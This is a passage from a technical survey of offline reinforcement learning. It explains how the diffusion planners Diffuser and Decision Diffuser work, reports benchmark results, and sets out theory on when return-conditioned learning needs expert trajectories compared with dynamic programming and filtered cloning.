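For example, a plan might consist only of a gripper's height at three moments, for which the denoising network outputs means of 0, 2 and 3 centimetres. If the predicted return is J = −(last height − 5)², it is highest when the last height is 5. The gradient for the last height is −2 × (3 − 5) = 4, and it is 0 for the others. With α = 0.1 and a variance of 0.5, the last height moves by 0.1 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.2, so the means become 0, 2 and 3.2. The sampler adds random noise, giving perhaps 0.3, 1.8 and 3.6, and then resets the first height to its true value of 0. In the next step, the network receives a plan with a sudden rise from 1.8 to 3.6. If the log contains only smooth lifts, the network will tend to raise the middle height. Late in the process, when the variance might be 0.01,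 the same gradient would move the last height by only 0.004. Guidance therefore changes the plan mostly in the early steps, and the last steps mainly make the plan consistent.

Diffuser still uses value estimates, since its return predictor J is a kind of value function. But it avoids dynamic programming, because J is trained on recorded returns and never on its own estimates. J can still be wrong about plans unlike those in the log, and following its gradient can push a plan towards such errors. Janner and colleagues set the guidance strength α to 0.1 everywhere except Hopper medium-expert, where they reduced it to 0.0001.

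### Reaching a goal by filling in the gaps

When the task is to reach a particular state, Diffuser needs no return predictor. It uses *inpainting*, which in image editing means filling in the missing part of a picture. The sampler writes the current state into the first column of the array and the goal into the last, and restores both after every denoising step, so the network has to fill the columns between them with plausible values. In the formula above, h(τ) is zero for every plan that does not contain the required states.

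Reward tasks also use inpainting to set the plan's first state to the current state, because the agent can't follow a plan that starts somewhere else. The agent carries out the first action of the finished plan, observes the new state and generates another plan. Replanning after each action corrects for differences between the plan and what happens. In the Maze2D experiments, however, Janner and colleagues generated a single plan, which the agent followed to the end.

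### How Decision Diffuser differs

Ajay, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Is Conditional Generative Modeling All You Need for Decision-Making?*, removed the separate return predictor. Their planner, Decision Diffuser, also generates only states. A second network, the *inverse dynamics model*, works out the action that leads from one state to the next:

aₜ = f(sₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Ajay and colleagues generate states and infer the actions with an inverse dynamics model, because actions such as joint torques change abruptly from step to step and are harder to generate. They tested this on a task in which a robot pushes a block, using data that ranged from random early behaviour to expert late behaviour. When the actions were smooth changes of position, the success rate was 87.3 per cent for generating actions directly and 87.8 per cent for inverse dynamics. With torques, the rates were 71.8 and 84.7 per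 cent. Lu and colleagues found the same pattern in 2025, when the two approaches were comparable on Maze2D but separate inverse dynamics did much better on Kitchen and AntMaze. Ajay and colleagues assume that consecutive states in a plan resemble pairs in the logged data, because the inverse dynamics model can otherwise output the wrong action.

To obtain a high return, Decision Diffuser uses *classifier-free guidance*. During training, the denoising network normally receives the trajectory's return, y, as an input, but a quarter of the time it receives an empty label, ∅, instead. One network thus learns to estimate the noise both with and without information about the return. At test time, the sampler combines the two estimates:

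ε̂ = ε_θ(x, ∅) + ω × [ε_θ(x, y) − ε_θ(x, ∅)]

Here x is the noisy sequence of states. If the estimate for one entry is 0.40 without the return and 0.60 with it, then ω = 1 gives 0.60, which is ordinary return conditioning. Setting ω = 1.4 gives 0.40 + 1.4 × 0.20 = 0.68, which exaggerates the difference that a high return makes. Ajay and colleagues used values of ω between 1.2 and 1.8. They scaled returns to between 0 and 1 and always requested a return of 1.

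Decision Diffuser is a return-conditioned method like the decision transformer, but it predicts states instead of actions. Ajay and colleagues argue that it avoids the errors a learned Q-function makes on actions missing from the data. They say guiding Diffuser by return would require a Q-function trained with dynamic programming, but Janner and colleagues had trained Diffuser's return predictor by plain regression. In tests by Lu and colleagues, the two kinds of guidance performed about equally well. Lu and colleagues suspect that the fixed return target limits classifier-free guidance, because the return still available changes during an episode. A decision transformer adjusts for this by subtracting the rewards it has received from its target.

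Decision Diffuser also samples at *low temperature*, meaning it adds less random noise at each denoising step. Halving the variance raised the score on Hopper medium-expert from 107.1 to 111.8, while removing the noise lowered it to 104.3.

An ablation on the three Hopper datasets helps separate the effects of these changes. Replacing Diffuser's return predictor with classifier-free guidance raised the score from 58.5 to 66.3 on medium and from 107.6 to 111.3 on medium-expert, but lowered it from 96.8 to 76.5 on medium-replay. Then generating only states, and inferring the actions with an inverse dynamics model, raised the scores to 79.3 on medium, 111.8 on medium-expert and 100 on medium-replay. Much of the improvement on the weaker data therefore came from changing how the planner produces actions.

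### Combining requirements

The label y can also stand for a constraint or a skill. To apply several at once, Decision Diffuser adds up their separate effects:

ε̂ = ε_θ(x, ∅) + ω × Σᵢ [ε_θ(x, yᵢ) − ε_θ(x, ∅)]

In a simple test, Ajay and colleagues trained the planner on 1,000 expert trajectories of a simulated robot. Each trajectory ended either inside a circle of radius 1 or outside a circle of radius 0.7. When they requested both conditions together, 91.3 per cent of the generated trajectories ended in the ring between the circles.

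The formula assumes that the conditions are independent given the trajectory. Ajay and colleagues report that it still works when this is not strictly true, as long as some trajectory can satisfy all the conditions. Impossible combinations produce incoherent behaviour. The method also has to add the noise estimates rather than the condition labels. When Ajay and colleagues fed the network the sum of two skill labels, it produced no recognisable gait, because it had never received such a label in training.

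### The results and the data behind them

The best-known results of the two planners come from very different data.

| Task | Result | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Maze2D | Diffuser 119.5, IQL 47.0 | A controller steering to random goals |
| D4RL locomotion, nine datasets | Diffuser 77.5, Decision Diffuser 81.8, CQL 77.6 | Three datasets half expert, six from partly trained agents |
| Kitchen, mixed and partial | Decision Diffuser 61, CQL 51.2 | Human demonstrations, few of them complete |
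| Stacking blocks as specified | Diffuser 52.3, Decision Diffuser 60.4, CQL 0 | 10,000 expert demonstrations |
| Combining a robot's gaits | Both gaits appear in the generated runs | 2,500 expert demonstrations of each gait |

The block-stacking and gait experiments used only expert data, so they test how flexibly a planner can use good demonstrations, but not whether it can do without them. An automatic planner, PDDLStream, generated the block-stacking demonstrations for Diffuser. Diffuser scored 58.7 out of 100 when it imitated them to build a tower and 58.9 when it had to rearrange blocks into a new pattern. Decision Diffuser learned from demonstrations that each satisfied one constraint, such as placing one block higher than another. It scored 60.4 on single constraints and 63.8 on combinations for which it had received no demonstrations.

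Ajay and colleagues trained Decision Diffuser on runs of a simulated four-legged robot bounding, pacing or trotting. They requested bounding and pacing together and used a classifier to label each moment of 1,000 generated runs. The classifier labelled about 60 per cent of the time as one requested gait and 38.5 per cent as the other, though the paper's text and table differ on which was which. The runs therefore switched between two expert behaviours that had never appeared together in training.

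The Maze2D results are the best evidence that a diffusion planner can succeed without expert trajectories for the test task. *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers* (2024) lists the average normalised score of the recorded behaviour as −12.6 in the smallest maze, −3.5 in the medium one and −1.7 in the large one. These scores are worse than a random policy's, yet Diffuser scored between 113.9 and 123.0.

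However, the log is better than those averages suggest. The controller that recorded it moved purposefully, but usually to places other than the goal. Lu and colleagues examined the future return from each recorded state in Maze2D and found a substantial amount of optimal and near-optimal experience. This is probably compatible with the poor averages, since a long recording can score badly overall and still contain efficient approaches to the goal. Diffuser had skilled movement to learn from, but no set of demonstrations aimed at that goal.

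The comparison with IQL also needs care, because Diffuser received the goal's position directly, while IQL had to find it from a reward that might be hundreds of steps away. Janner and colleagues addressed this in a second test, in which the goal changed every episode and IQL received it as an input. IQL averaged 16.9 and Diffuser, without retraining, scored 129.4, so knowing the goal was evidently not enough for IQL. But the result does not generalise to all value learning. Lu and colleagues list a score of 159.8 on the standard mazes for a later method that generates single actions by diffusion and trains them with Q-learning, close to the 163.6 of their own best planner. Both original planners also average below 15 on the medium and large AntMaze datasets.

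**Locomotion.** An average over nine datasets hides how the planners do on each kind of data. Grouping the published scores by dataset type gives the following averages:

| | Medium | Medium-replay | Medium-expert | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded behaviour | 49.0 | 19.0 | – | – |
| Behaviour cloning | 56.9 | 26.9 | 71.7 | 51.9 |
| Decision transformer | 61.4 | 62.0 | 100.8 | 74.7 |
| CQL | 58.3 | 72.6 | 101.9 | 77.6 |
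| Diffuser | 65.6 | 67.3 | 99.7 | 77.5 |
| Decision Diffuser | 70.3 | 71.4 | 103.7 | 81.8 |

Decision Diffuser's lead over CQL comes almost entirely from the medium datasets, and more than half of it from Hopper medium alone, where Decision Diffuser scored 79.3 and CQL 58.5. The recorded behaviour in that dataset averages 44.3, with a standard deviation of 12.3, so Decision Diffuser performed far above the typical trajectory without needing mostly expert data. It is unclear from these scores whether it reproduced a few unusually good attempts or combined parts of several.

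Small differences in the overall average mean little. Ajay and colleagues list Diffuser at 75.3 on the same nine datasets, 2.2 points below Janner and colleagues' figure. Lu and colleagues found that methods that use diffusion to generate single actions did better on locomotion than any diffusion planner. They reason that running fast requires little planning.

On the Kitchen benchmark, Decision Diffuser scored 65 on the mixed dataset, in which no demonstration completes the whole task, and 57 on the partial dataset, in which some do. These scores don't show that a planner can learn the whole task without complete demonstrations, because they measure the share of the four subtasks finished. A score of 65 means an average of 2.6 subtasks per episode, which a planner can reach by carrying out subtasks that people demonstrated, without ever completing all four in one episode.

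The best planner in the 2025 study had the opposite pattern, scoring 94.0 on partial and 73.6 on mixed. It came close to solving the full task only where the log contained complete solutions. Published scores also vary for the older planner, Decision Diffuser. Lu and colleagues list it at 75.0 on the mixed dataset instead of 65, a gap about as large as its average lead over CQL.

### The cost of denoising

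To choose an action, a diffusion planner runs its network at every denoising step, rather than once like a decision transformer. Ajay and colleagues measured an average of 1.26 seconds per action for Decision Diffuser with 100 steps on Hopper medium-expert. At that speed, a 1,000-action episode takes 21 minutes. *Accelerating Diffusion Planners in Offline RL via Reward-Aware Consistency Trajectory Distillation* (2025) timed Diffuser at 0.644 seconds per action with 20 steps, on a different dataset and an older graphics card.

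Janner and colleagues proposed a remedy called *warm-starting*. Most of the old plan is still useful after the agent has taken an action, so the planner adds a little noise to it and runs only the last few denoising steps. For Decision Diffuser, 40 steps took 0.48 seconds and did not reduce performance, and 20 steps took 0.21 seconds with a minimal loss. With 5 steps, planning took 0.06 seconds, and the score fell by less than 20 per cent. *Model-Based Diffusion Sampling for Predictive Control in Offline Decision Making* (2025) also uses warm-starting. It reports a score of 94.9 on Hopper medium-expert with 10 steps and 58 milliseconds per action, but its planner needs about 20 steps to match the full process.

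Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Diffusion Planning with Temporal Diffusion*, argue that warm-starting lowers plan quality for a limited gain in speed. Their planner deliberately leaves the distant part of a plan vague by keeping more noise in each later step, from none in the first action to almost pure noise in the last step. Once the agent has carried out the first action, the planner removes that column, adds a column of noise at the end and denoises the whole array slightly, often by a single step, so that the next action is clear. If what happens differs too much from the plan, the planner starts again from scratch. On D4RL, it made decisions 11 to 24.8 times as often as planners that start from scratch at every step, with similar or better scores.

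Another option is to train a model that needs only one denoising step. *Accelerating Diffusion Planners* does this by distillation, training a fast model to reproduce the output of a slow one. *Efficient and Uncertainty-Aware Diffusion Framework for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that using eight denoising steps instead of one raised the expected return only from about 81.8 to 84.0, although its plans cover just eight time steps.

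The acceptable delay depends on the machine. *Safe and Stylized Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Driving via Diffusion Model* (2026) describes a planner on a real vehicle that uses 15 denoising steps instead of 1,000 and produces a new trajectory about every 93 milliseconds. In *SearchDiffusion* (2026), a four-legged robot searched for objects in ten real environments and succeeded about 80 per cent of the time. An external computer did the planning, because the robot's own would have taken 3.6 to 3.8 seconds per plan. The robot moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second and followed up to 16 positions of each plan before it needed another.

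A walking robot leaves much less time for planning. In *Flexible Locomotion Learning with Diffusion Model Predictive Control*, Huang, Balim and colleagues (2025) controlled a Unitree Go2 robot 50 times a second with a planner that uses Diffuser-style guidance. They cut the delay from 198 to 21 milliseconds by reusing earlier plans and computing each new plan while the robot carried out the last three actions of the old one. The robot passed all three tests (walking forwards, turning and walking backwards) only when the planner also cleared its stored plans from time to time. A faster sampler with three denoising steps failed all three.

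Huang and colleagues first trained the planner on 4,000 simulated demonstrations from a policy trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. After this training, the real robot completed a 10-metre walk in 20 per cent of trials at 0.5 metres per second and in none at 1 metre per second. They then ran the planner in simulation under varied physical conditions and retrained it on the trajectories it produced, giving more weight to those with high returns. The robot then succeeded in every trial at both speeds. The demonstrations had all come from a single unchanging simulated environment, so their narrow range may have limited the planner more than their quality did.

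## The case that return conditioning needs expert trajectories

Decision transformers and diffusion planners both learn what the behaviour policy did and then favour the behaviour that led to high returns. How far they can improve on the logged data depends on how often it contains such behaviour. In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) found that conditioning on a high return requires stronger assumptions about the data and the environment than dynamic programming does to produce the best policy.

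Their analysis begins with an ideal learner, with unlimited data and a network that fits the data perfectly, so any remaining failure comes from the method itself. It also covers the decision transformer, provided that the "state" includes the history of the episode.

### Conditioning as reweighting

Let β(a | s) be the probability that the behaviour policy takes action a in state s, g the return that follows, and f the target return. An ideal return-conditioned policy π_f takes each action as often as the behaviour policy took it in the cases where the target return followed. By Bayes' rule, this is

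π_f(a | s) = β(a | s) × P(g = f | s, a) / P(g = f | s)

where P stands for probabilities under the behaviour policy. The fraction compares how often the target return followed this action with how often it followed from this state overall.

Suppose the behaviour policy takes a good action 10 per cent of the time, and a high return follows in half of those cases. It takes a bad action the other 90 per cent of the time, and a high return follows in 5 per cent of those. A high return therefore follows in 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 9.5 per cent of all cases. Conditioning on a high return multiplies the probability of the good action by 0.5 / 0.095, or about 5.3, which raises it from 10 to about 53 per cent, so the conditioned policy still takes the bad action about 47 per cent of the time.

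A learner that compared average returns would take the good action every time. The conditioned policy takes the bad action 47 per cent of the time, and whether this does any harm depends on why that action sometimes led to a high return. If the high return came from the behaviour policy's later choices, the conditioned policy can make the same choices and still earn it. If it came from luck, the conditioned policy cannot reproduce it and would earn the high return about 29 per cent of the time. That is three times as often as the behaviour policy, but well below the 50 per cent it would achieve by always taking the good action.

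### When conditioning finds the best policy

The first theorem of Brandfonbrener and colleagues therefore assumes an almost predictable environment. It has three conditions:

- **Return coverage.** From every starting state, the behaviour policy achieves the target return with a probability of at least α.
- **Near-determinism.** Each action in each state has one normal reward and one normal next state, and the probability of anything else is at most ε.
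- **Consistency.** The target falls by the reward received at each step, as it does in a decision transformer.

If each reward lies between 0 and 1 and an episode lasts H steps, then

average target − J(π_f) ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

where J(π_f) is the average return that the policy actually earns. For a 20-step episode with ε = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the policy falls short of its target by at most 0.001 × 12 × 400 = 4.8, out of a maximum return of 20. With α = 0.01 the bound is 40.8, which exceeds the maximum return and so guarantees nothing. Small examples, in which chance misleads the policy, show that the dependence on ε and α is real and not a weakness of the proof.

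If the environment is fully deterministic, ε is 0 and the policy earns exactly what the user asks for. The proof shows why. After the first action, the probability of still reaching the target equals the probability of earning the reduced target from the next state. That number is the numerator of the first fraction in Bayes' rule and the denominator of the second. When the fractions for all the steps are multiplied together, these terms cancel, leaving

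P(τ under π_f) = P(τ under β) / P(g = f | s₁)

for every trajectory τ that earns the target return, and zero for all others. The ideal policy repeats trajectories that the behaviour policy already produces, in the same proportions, and drops those with a different return.

The conditioned policy can therefore earn an expert return only if the behaviour policy produces an expert trajectory at least occasionally. With unlimited data, one expert trajectory in a million would be enough. This supports the claim that the log must contain some expert trajectories, but contradicts the claim that most must be expert. The conditioned policy can earn no more than the return of the best trajectory the behaviour policy can produce, which may be far above the behaviour policy's average.

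### The price of rare returns

With a finite log, rarity matters. The second theorem compares the ideal policy π_f with the policy π̂_f that a network learns from the data. It requires coverage of at least α in every state, for the target that applies there, and it has two new quantities. C is the largest factor by which the ideal policy visits any state more often than the behaviour policy did. L is the network's average error in predicting the behaviour policy's actions, measured as a divergence between probability distributions. The bound is

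J(π_f) − J(π̂_f) ≤ (C/α) × H² × √(2L)

The factor 1/α appears because training averages the error over all the returns in the log, while the user asks for only one. If one trajectory in a hundred has the target return, the network can be badly wrong about those trajectories with little effect on its average error.

For a log of N trajectories, the bound becomes proportional to (C/α) × H² / N^(1/4), plus a term for what the network cannot represent. If coverage α falls tenfold, the log must grow 10,000-fold to keep the same guarantee. This requirement may be too pessimistic, since Brandfonbrener and colleagues do not know whether the fourth root is necessary. But a log needs about 1/α trajectories to contain even one example of the target return.

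A dataset can be sufficient even if only a few per cent of its trajectories succeed. In the Key-to-Door experiment, the decision transformer learned from random behaviour that succeeded about 3 per cent of the time.

### An example where coverage vanishes

Coverage can also shrink exponentially with the length of the episode, even in a deterministic environment. Brandfonbrener and colleagues demonstrate this with four states and two actions. In the first state, the agent chooses between a good branch, where one action gives a reward of 1 per step, and a bad branch, where one action gives 0.5. In either branch, the other action permanently ends the rewards. The behaviour policy chooses each branch half the time, but it takes the rewarded action only 10 per cent of the time in the good branch and 50 per cent in the bad one.

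A return of k requires k paying steps in the good branch and 2k in the bad one. Leaving aside the step that ends the run, the probabilities are

good branch: 0.5 × 0.1ᵏ

bad branch: 0.5 × 0.5²ᵏ = 0.5 × 0.25ᵏ

Each extra point of target return therefore makes the bad branch 2.5 times more likely relative to the good one, so a higher target makes the first decision worse. This changes only when the target exceeds H/2, because the bad branch cannot return more than that. The probability of such a return is at most 0.5 × 0.1^(H/2), or at most one in 20 billion trajectories for a 20-step episode.

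In a log of 10,000 trajectories, the highest return would typically be about 6 and come from the bad branch, while the best return from the good branch would be 3 or 4. A user who sensibly asked for the highest return in the log would get a policy that takes the bad branch.

*How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the consistency condition. Its method resets the target in every state to the highest return-to-go that the behaviour policy achieves from there, which a second network estimates from the log. In a deterministic environment, this does at least as well as any consistent target. However, the error bound also contains a factor of 1/coverage, where coverage now means the probability of that highest return in each state. In the branching example, conditioning on the highest recorded return from the first state still leads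 to the bad branch.

Their own maze test shows that the method depends on how rare the good trajectories are. The second network targets an upper quantile of the recorded returns. When 10 per cent of the trajectories ran straight to the goal, the 0.95 quantile worked and the 0.85 quantile failed. When only 1 per cent did so, the 0.90 quantile failed and the method needed the 0.99 quantile.

### Why dynamic programming needs only single transitions

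Bellman backups handle the branching example easily. They use the transition in the good branch that gives a reward of 1 and leads back to the same state. About 5 per cent of the trajectories contain this transition, or 500 in a log of 10,000. Each further backup adds 1 to the value of the good branch, until it is about twice that of the bad branch, even though no recorded trajectory had a return close to that value.

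This relies on the transition rules being the same at every step of the episode. If they changed from step to step, the learner would need to find the rewarded action at, say, step 15 of the good branch, and only trajectories with a long run of rewarded steps get that far.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues compare their bounds with the best one they could find for a value-based method, an algorithm that deliberately underestimates values. The bound on its error has one term proportional to H² × √(C/N) and another for the limits of the network. C is the largest ratio, across all states and actions, of how often the best policy takes an action in a state to how often the behaviour policy did.

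| | Return conditioning | Dynamic programming |
|---|---|---|
| The log must cover | The target return, from every relevant state | The states and actions of the best policy |
| Role of chance | Almost none allowed | No restriction |
| Target return | The user must know it | Not needed |
| The network must represent | The conditioned policy | The values and the result of every backup |
| Error falls with N as | 1/N^(1/4) | 1/N^(1/2) in theory, 1/N^(1/5) for the practical version |

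There is no clear winner in the last row, because nobody can run the faster value-based version efficiently. The main disadvantage of return conditioning is in the first row, where coverage of the target return can be exponentially small even when the individual transitions are well covered.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues attribute the exponential growth in the data required to the use of information about whole trajectories. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) makes this more precise by studying logs that record only a total reward, possibly noisy, for each trajectory. Its algorithm looks for step rewards that add up to the recorded totals while learning a value function from those rewards by Bellman backups. If the log covers the best policy's actions at every step, the algorithm's error is at most proportional to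 H² × √(C/N), ignoring logarithmic factors. Ren and Xie prove that no algorithm restricted to such totals can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. Learning from totals alone takes H times as many trajectories as the best known results require when the log includes step rewards.

The exponential data requirement therefore arises because return conditioning relies on trajectories with the right total return without identifying which steps produced it. Logging only total returns does not by itself create this requirement.

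Ren and Xie also identify a case that is hard for every method. If a trajectory counts as a success only when all H steps succeed, and the log records only that outcome, any offline learner may need on the order of 2ᴴ trajectories, or about a million for 20 steps. Failed attempts then contain almost no information about which step went wrong, so they are of little use for value learning either.

### The same reweighting in diffusion planners

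Guided diffusion samples plans from p(τ) × h(τ), where p is the learned probability of a trajectory and h expresses what the user wants. If h is 1 for plans with the target return and 0 for all others, the result in a deterministic environment is the distribution derived above for an ideal return-conditioned policy. The decision transformer reaches this distribution by reweighting one action at a time, while the planner reweights whole plans.

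Diffuser uses a gentler h, the exponential of the total reward. In the branching example, each rewarded step multiplies the weight of a good-branch plan by 0.1 × e, or 0.27, and that of a bad-branch plan by 0.5 × √e, or 0.82, so bad-branch plans still get most of the weight. Long runs in the good branch would outweigh those in the bad branch only if h were the exponential of more than 3.2 times the total reward.

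Stronger guidance does produce a better policy from the same log. Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, analyse this for policies that generate single actions. They multiply the behaviour policy by a factor that increases with an action's advantage, with the factor raised to a power w, and prove that the expected return cannot fall. The power w corresponds to the strength of classifier-free guidance. In the example at the start of this section, the good action has a probability of 53 per cent at w = 1, 74 per cent at w = 1.4 (a typical strength for Decision Diffuser) and 92 per cent at w = 2.

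In experiments, stronger guidance improved the policies up to a point, after which performance fell. On goal-reaching tasks, the method needed no value function and sometimes doubled the success rate of plain goal-conditioned cloning. But no guidance strength w can make the policy choose an action that has zero probability under the behaviour policy.

So far we have assumed that p matches the behaviour policy's distribution, but a real diffusion model may also generate plans that the behaviour policy would never produce.

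*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) explains how this happens for images. A model that learned its training objective perfectly on a finite dataset could only reproduce the training examples, because each denoising step would pull the image towards the examples it most resembles until only one remained. Convolutional networks cannot learn the objective perfectly, because each part of their output depends only on nearby pixels and they treat a pattern the same way wherever it occurs. Using only these two restrictions, the theory predicted the individual images that trained networks produced, with a median r² of about 0.95 on four datasets. The images were mosaics of patches from different training examples. The theory was less accurate for networks with attention layers, with a median r² of about 0.77 on one dataset.

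Diffuser's filters have similar restrictions along the time axis. When Janner and colleagues trained it only on straight paths, it also generated V-shaped ones by switching from one recorded line to another where they crossed. *What Do You Need for Diverse Trajectory Composition in Diffusion Planning?* (2025) finds that the same two properties are key to combining trajectories this way in navigation tasks. It reports that most current planners cannot do this by default, but that changes to the architecture, the data or the sampling procedure can make it possible.

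In the branching example, a planner of this kind might do better than the Bayes formula suggests. About 0.5 per cent of the trajectories contain two rewarded steps in a row in the good branch, and a model that learns only local patterns could extend them into a long run. However, the planner would favour that plan only if the return predictor assigned it a higher return than any in the predictor's training data.

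Once a planner goes beyond the logged data, its plans are also no longer guaranteed to be feasible. According to *Compositional Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion for Extendable Planning* (2025), a general limitation of current planners is that they can propose physically impossible movements in unfamiliar states.

Some planners are designed to build long plans from short ones. The method in *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* (2025), for example, learns only from short segments and joins them at test time. *Energy-based Compositional Diffusion Planning* (2026) argues that such methods average or overwrite the overlapping parts in a way that matches no overall probability distribution. If so, p(τ) × h(τ) does not describe these planners, and the Bayes argument neither limits nor guarantees their performance.

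### Tests of return coverage

Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested whether trained networks escape the limits of the ideal learner. In their main experiment, a point moves around a plane with a goal region in the centre. The behaviour policy is a random walk that drifts towards the top right, and each log contains 100 trajectories of 400 steps. The three versions of the task differ only in the reward, so state coverage is the same while return coverage varies:

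| Reward | High returns in the log | Result for return conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in the goal, −1 in a ring around it | Extremely rare | No positive returns |
| 1 in the goal, 0 elsewhere | Rare | Poor |
| 1 in the goal, decreasing with distance | More common | Good, though below IQL |

Because the ring covers a larger area than the goal, a random walk that reaches the goal has usually spent more time in the ring, so its total return is negative. Return conditioning then has hardly any positive examples, even though the log contains trajectories that enter the goal.

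Both return-conditioned methods, the decision transformer and RvS (a simpler network that receives only the current state and the target), failed with the ring. This agrees with the theory, but the evidence is limited to a small, artificial task and three training runs per method.

The D4RL results fit the same pattern. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that value-based methods had their clearest advantage on AntMaze, where the log contains few or no efficient routes to the goal. Liu and colleagues found that RvS scored about 60 in the smallest AntMaze maze and 0.1 in the medium "play" maze. Their improved method scored only 0.4 in the medium maze, so choosing better targets did not compensate for missing trajectories.

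Liu and colleagues also show how much the score depends on the target return when the log lacks high returns. They ran RvS with targets set at 70, 90 and 110 per cent of the way from a random policy's return to an expert's. On HalfCheetah medium, which comes from a mediocre policy, the score fell from 43.1 to 36.8 and then 25.5 as the target rose. On Walker2d medium-expert, half of which is expert data, it rose from 65.1 to 69.2 and then 106.2. A user who did not know what the log contained could choose the wrong end of this range and lose about 40 per cent of the achievable score on either task. With targets estimated from the log, their method scored 42.2 on HalfCheetah and 105.2 on Walker2d, close to the best result for each.

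### The demands of dynamic programming

Dynamic programming's bound does not settle the matter, because it too depends on a difficult condition. A value network must be able to represent the correct values, which is called realisability. The standard guarantees also require *Bellman completeness*, which means that the network can represent the backup of any function it can represent. A larger network does not necessarily help, because it can represent more functions and must represent their backups too.

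In *Free from Bellman Completeness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) construct a family of deterministic environments where the best policy and its values follow patterns simple enough for a small network to represent, however many states there are, but the rewards vary irregularly from state to state. If Q-learning starts with all its estimates at zero, the first backup produces the reward function itself, so a Bellman-complete network must be able to represent every irregularity. Zhou and colleagues prove that a two-layer value network therefore needs hidden units in proportion to the number of states, whereas a return-conditioned network needs only a constant number.

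Coverage alone is not enough for value learning. *A Tutorial* (2025), a survey of the theory, summarizes results for the case where values are linear functions of a set of features. A learner may then need an impractically large amount of data even if the network can represent the values of every policy and the log covers the states that every policy reaches. This problem does not arise if Bellman completeness also holds, or if the log was recorded by running a policy rather than collected as arbitrary transitions.

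Zhou and colleagues state that the success of return conditioning in their environments depends on having an expert trajectory in the data, so these results do not show that it can work without one. Q-learning loses its guarantee without Bellman completeness, but it may still work. Each side has found environments where the other's main assumption fails, and logged data from a real task may satisfy both assumptions or neither.

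The more familiar complaint about value learning is instability in practice, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues concede that these algorithms are often unstable and hard to debug. Of the two they tested, TD3+BC, which adds a behaviour-cloning term to an online algorithm, struggled even on the point-mass task with the helpful distance-based reward, while IQL was more reliable.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues' clearest case in favour of return conditioning is the pen task for Adroit's simulated hand. The human dataset has only 25 trajectories, so it covers few states, but the demonstrations are good and the reward is informative at every step. The decision transformer outperformed every other method. RvS and IQL performed about as well as each other, and TD3+BC was highly unstable. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suggest that the decision transformer's use of history may explain its lead over IQL,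 in which case the lead would not come from return conditioning itself.

The value-based methods recovered on the same task's expert dataset, which has 5,000 trajectories. Brandfonbrener and colleagues attribute this to better state coverage, but the demonstrations are also higher quality, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

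## The case that cloning the best trajectories is enough

In a deterministic environment, an ideal return-conditioned policy repeats only the trajectories that earned the target return. Filtered behaviour cloning produces much the same policy more simply, by deleting the low-return trajectories before training and cloning the rest, without return tokens or a transformer. If it performs as well as a decision transformer, the target return probably does little more than select which trajectories the model copies.

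The argument is strongest when each attempt at a task either succeeds or fails. On Robomimic's Lift task, the return-to-go is 1 at every step of a successful attempt and 0 at every step of a failed one, so it only labels the whole trajectory as good or bad. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, a network conditioned on a return of 1 and a network that clones only the successes both learn how often each action occurred in each state among the successes. Any difference between them must come from limited data or from the networks themselves.

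### How far copying successes can improve a policy

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, treats filtered cloning and return conditioning as versions of one operation, the same reweighting by Bayes' rule as before, with success in place of the target return. Let Q be the behaviour policy's probability of eventually succeeding after a given action in a given state. Russo proves that the new policy's success rate exceeds the old one's, in relative terms, by at least

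(standard deviation of Q across actions / mean of Q across actions)²

This quantity cannot be negative, so copying successes exactly never makes the policy worse, but the improvement may be tiny. Suppose one option succeeds 49.5 per cent of the time and another 50.5 per cent, and the behaviour policy chooses each equally often. The better option then accounts for 50.5 per cent of the successes. A policy that copies those successes succeeds 50.005 per cent of the time instead of 50 per cent, which closes only 1 per cent of the gap to always choosing the better option.

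Brun and Sun (2026) prove in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that repeating the process converges to the best policy available among the actions the first policy already tried. In Russo's example, each round multiplies the odds of the better option by 0.505/0.495, so it takes about 230 rounds to choose that option 99 per cent of the time. But every round needs outcomes from the updated policy, which an offline learner cannot collect.

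Filtered cloning is common where researchers can collect new attempts. Russo notes that developers of language models sample many answers, keep the good ones and train on them. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) uses filtered cloning as a baseline for π0.5, a large robot-control model. For each task, the model makes 30 attempts and then trains on the successful ones.

### Percentile cloning in the 2021 paper

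When Chen and colleagues introduced the decision transformer, they asked whether cloning the best trajectories would be enough. They tested this with percentile behaviour cloning, which ranks the data by episode return and clones only the top 10, 25 or 40 per cent of time steps.

| Data | Decision transformer | Best 10% | Best 25% | Best 40% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight medium and medium-replay datasets | 56.1 | 56.7 | 52.7 | 49.4 | 39.5 |
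| Hopper medium | 67.6 | 65.9 | 65.2 | 65.3 | 63.9 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 82.7 | 70.6 | 58.6 | 31.0 | 27.6 |
| Atari Breakout | 267.5 | 28.5 | 73.5 | 108.2 | 138.9 |
| Atari Pong | 106.1 | 2.5 | 13.3 | 72.7 | 85.2 |

The averages in the first row, 56.1 and 56.7, are often quoted as D4RL results, but two of the eight datasets come from Reacher, a goal-reaching task that Chen and colleagues added. The decision transformer's eight listed scores also average 54.9, not 56.1. The two methods tie on the six D4RL datasets alone, where the decision transformer averages 61.7 and cloning the best 10 per cent averages 61.6.

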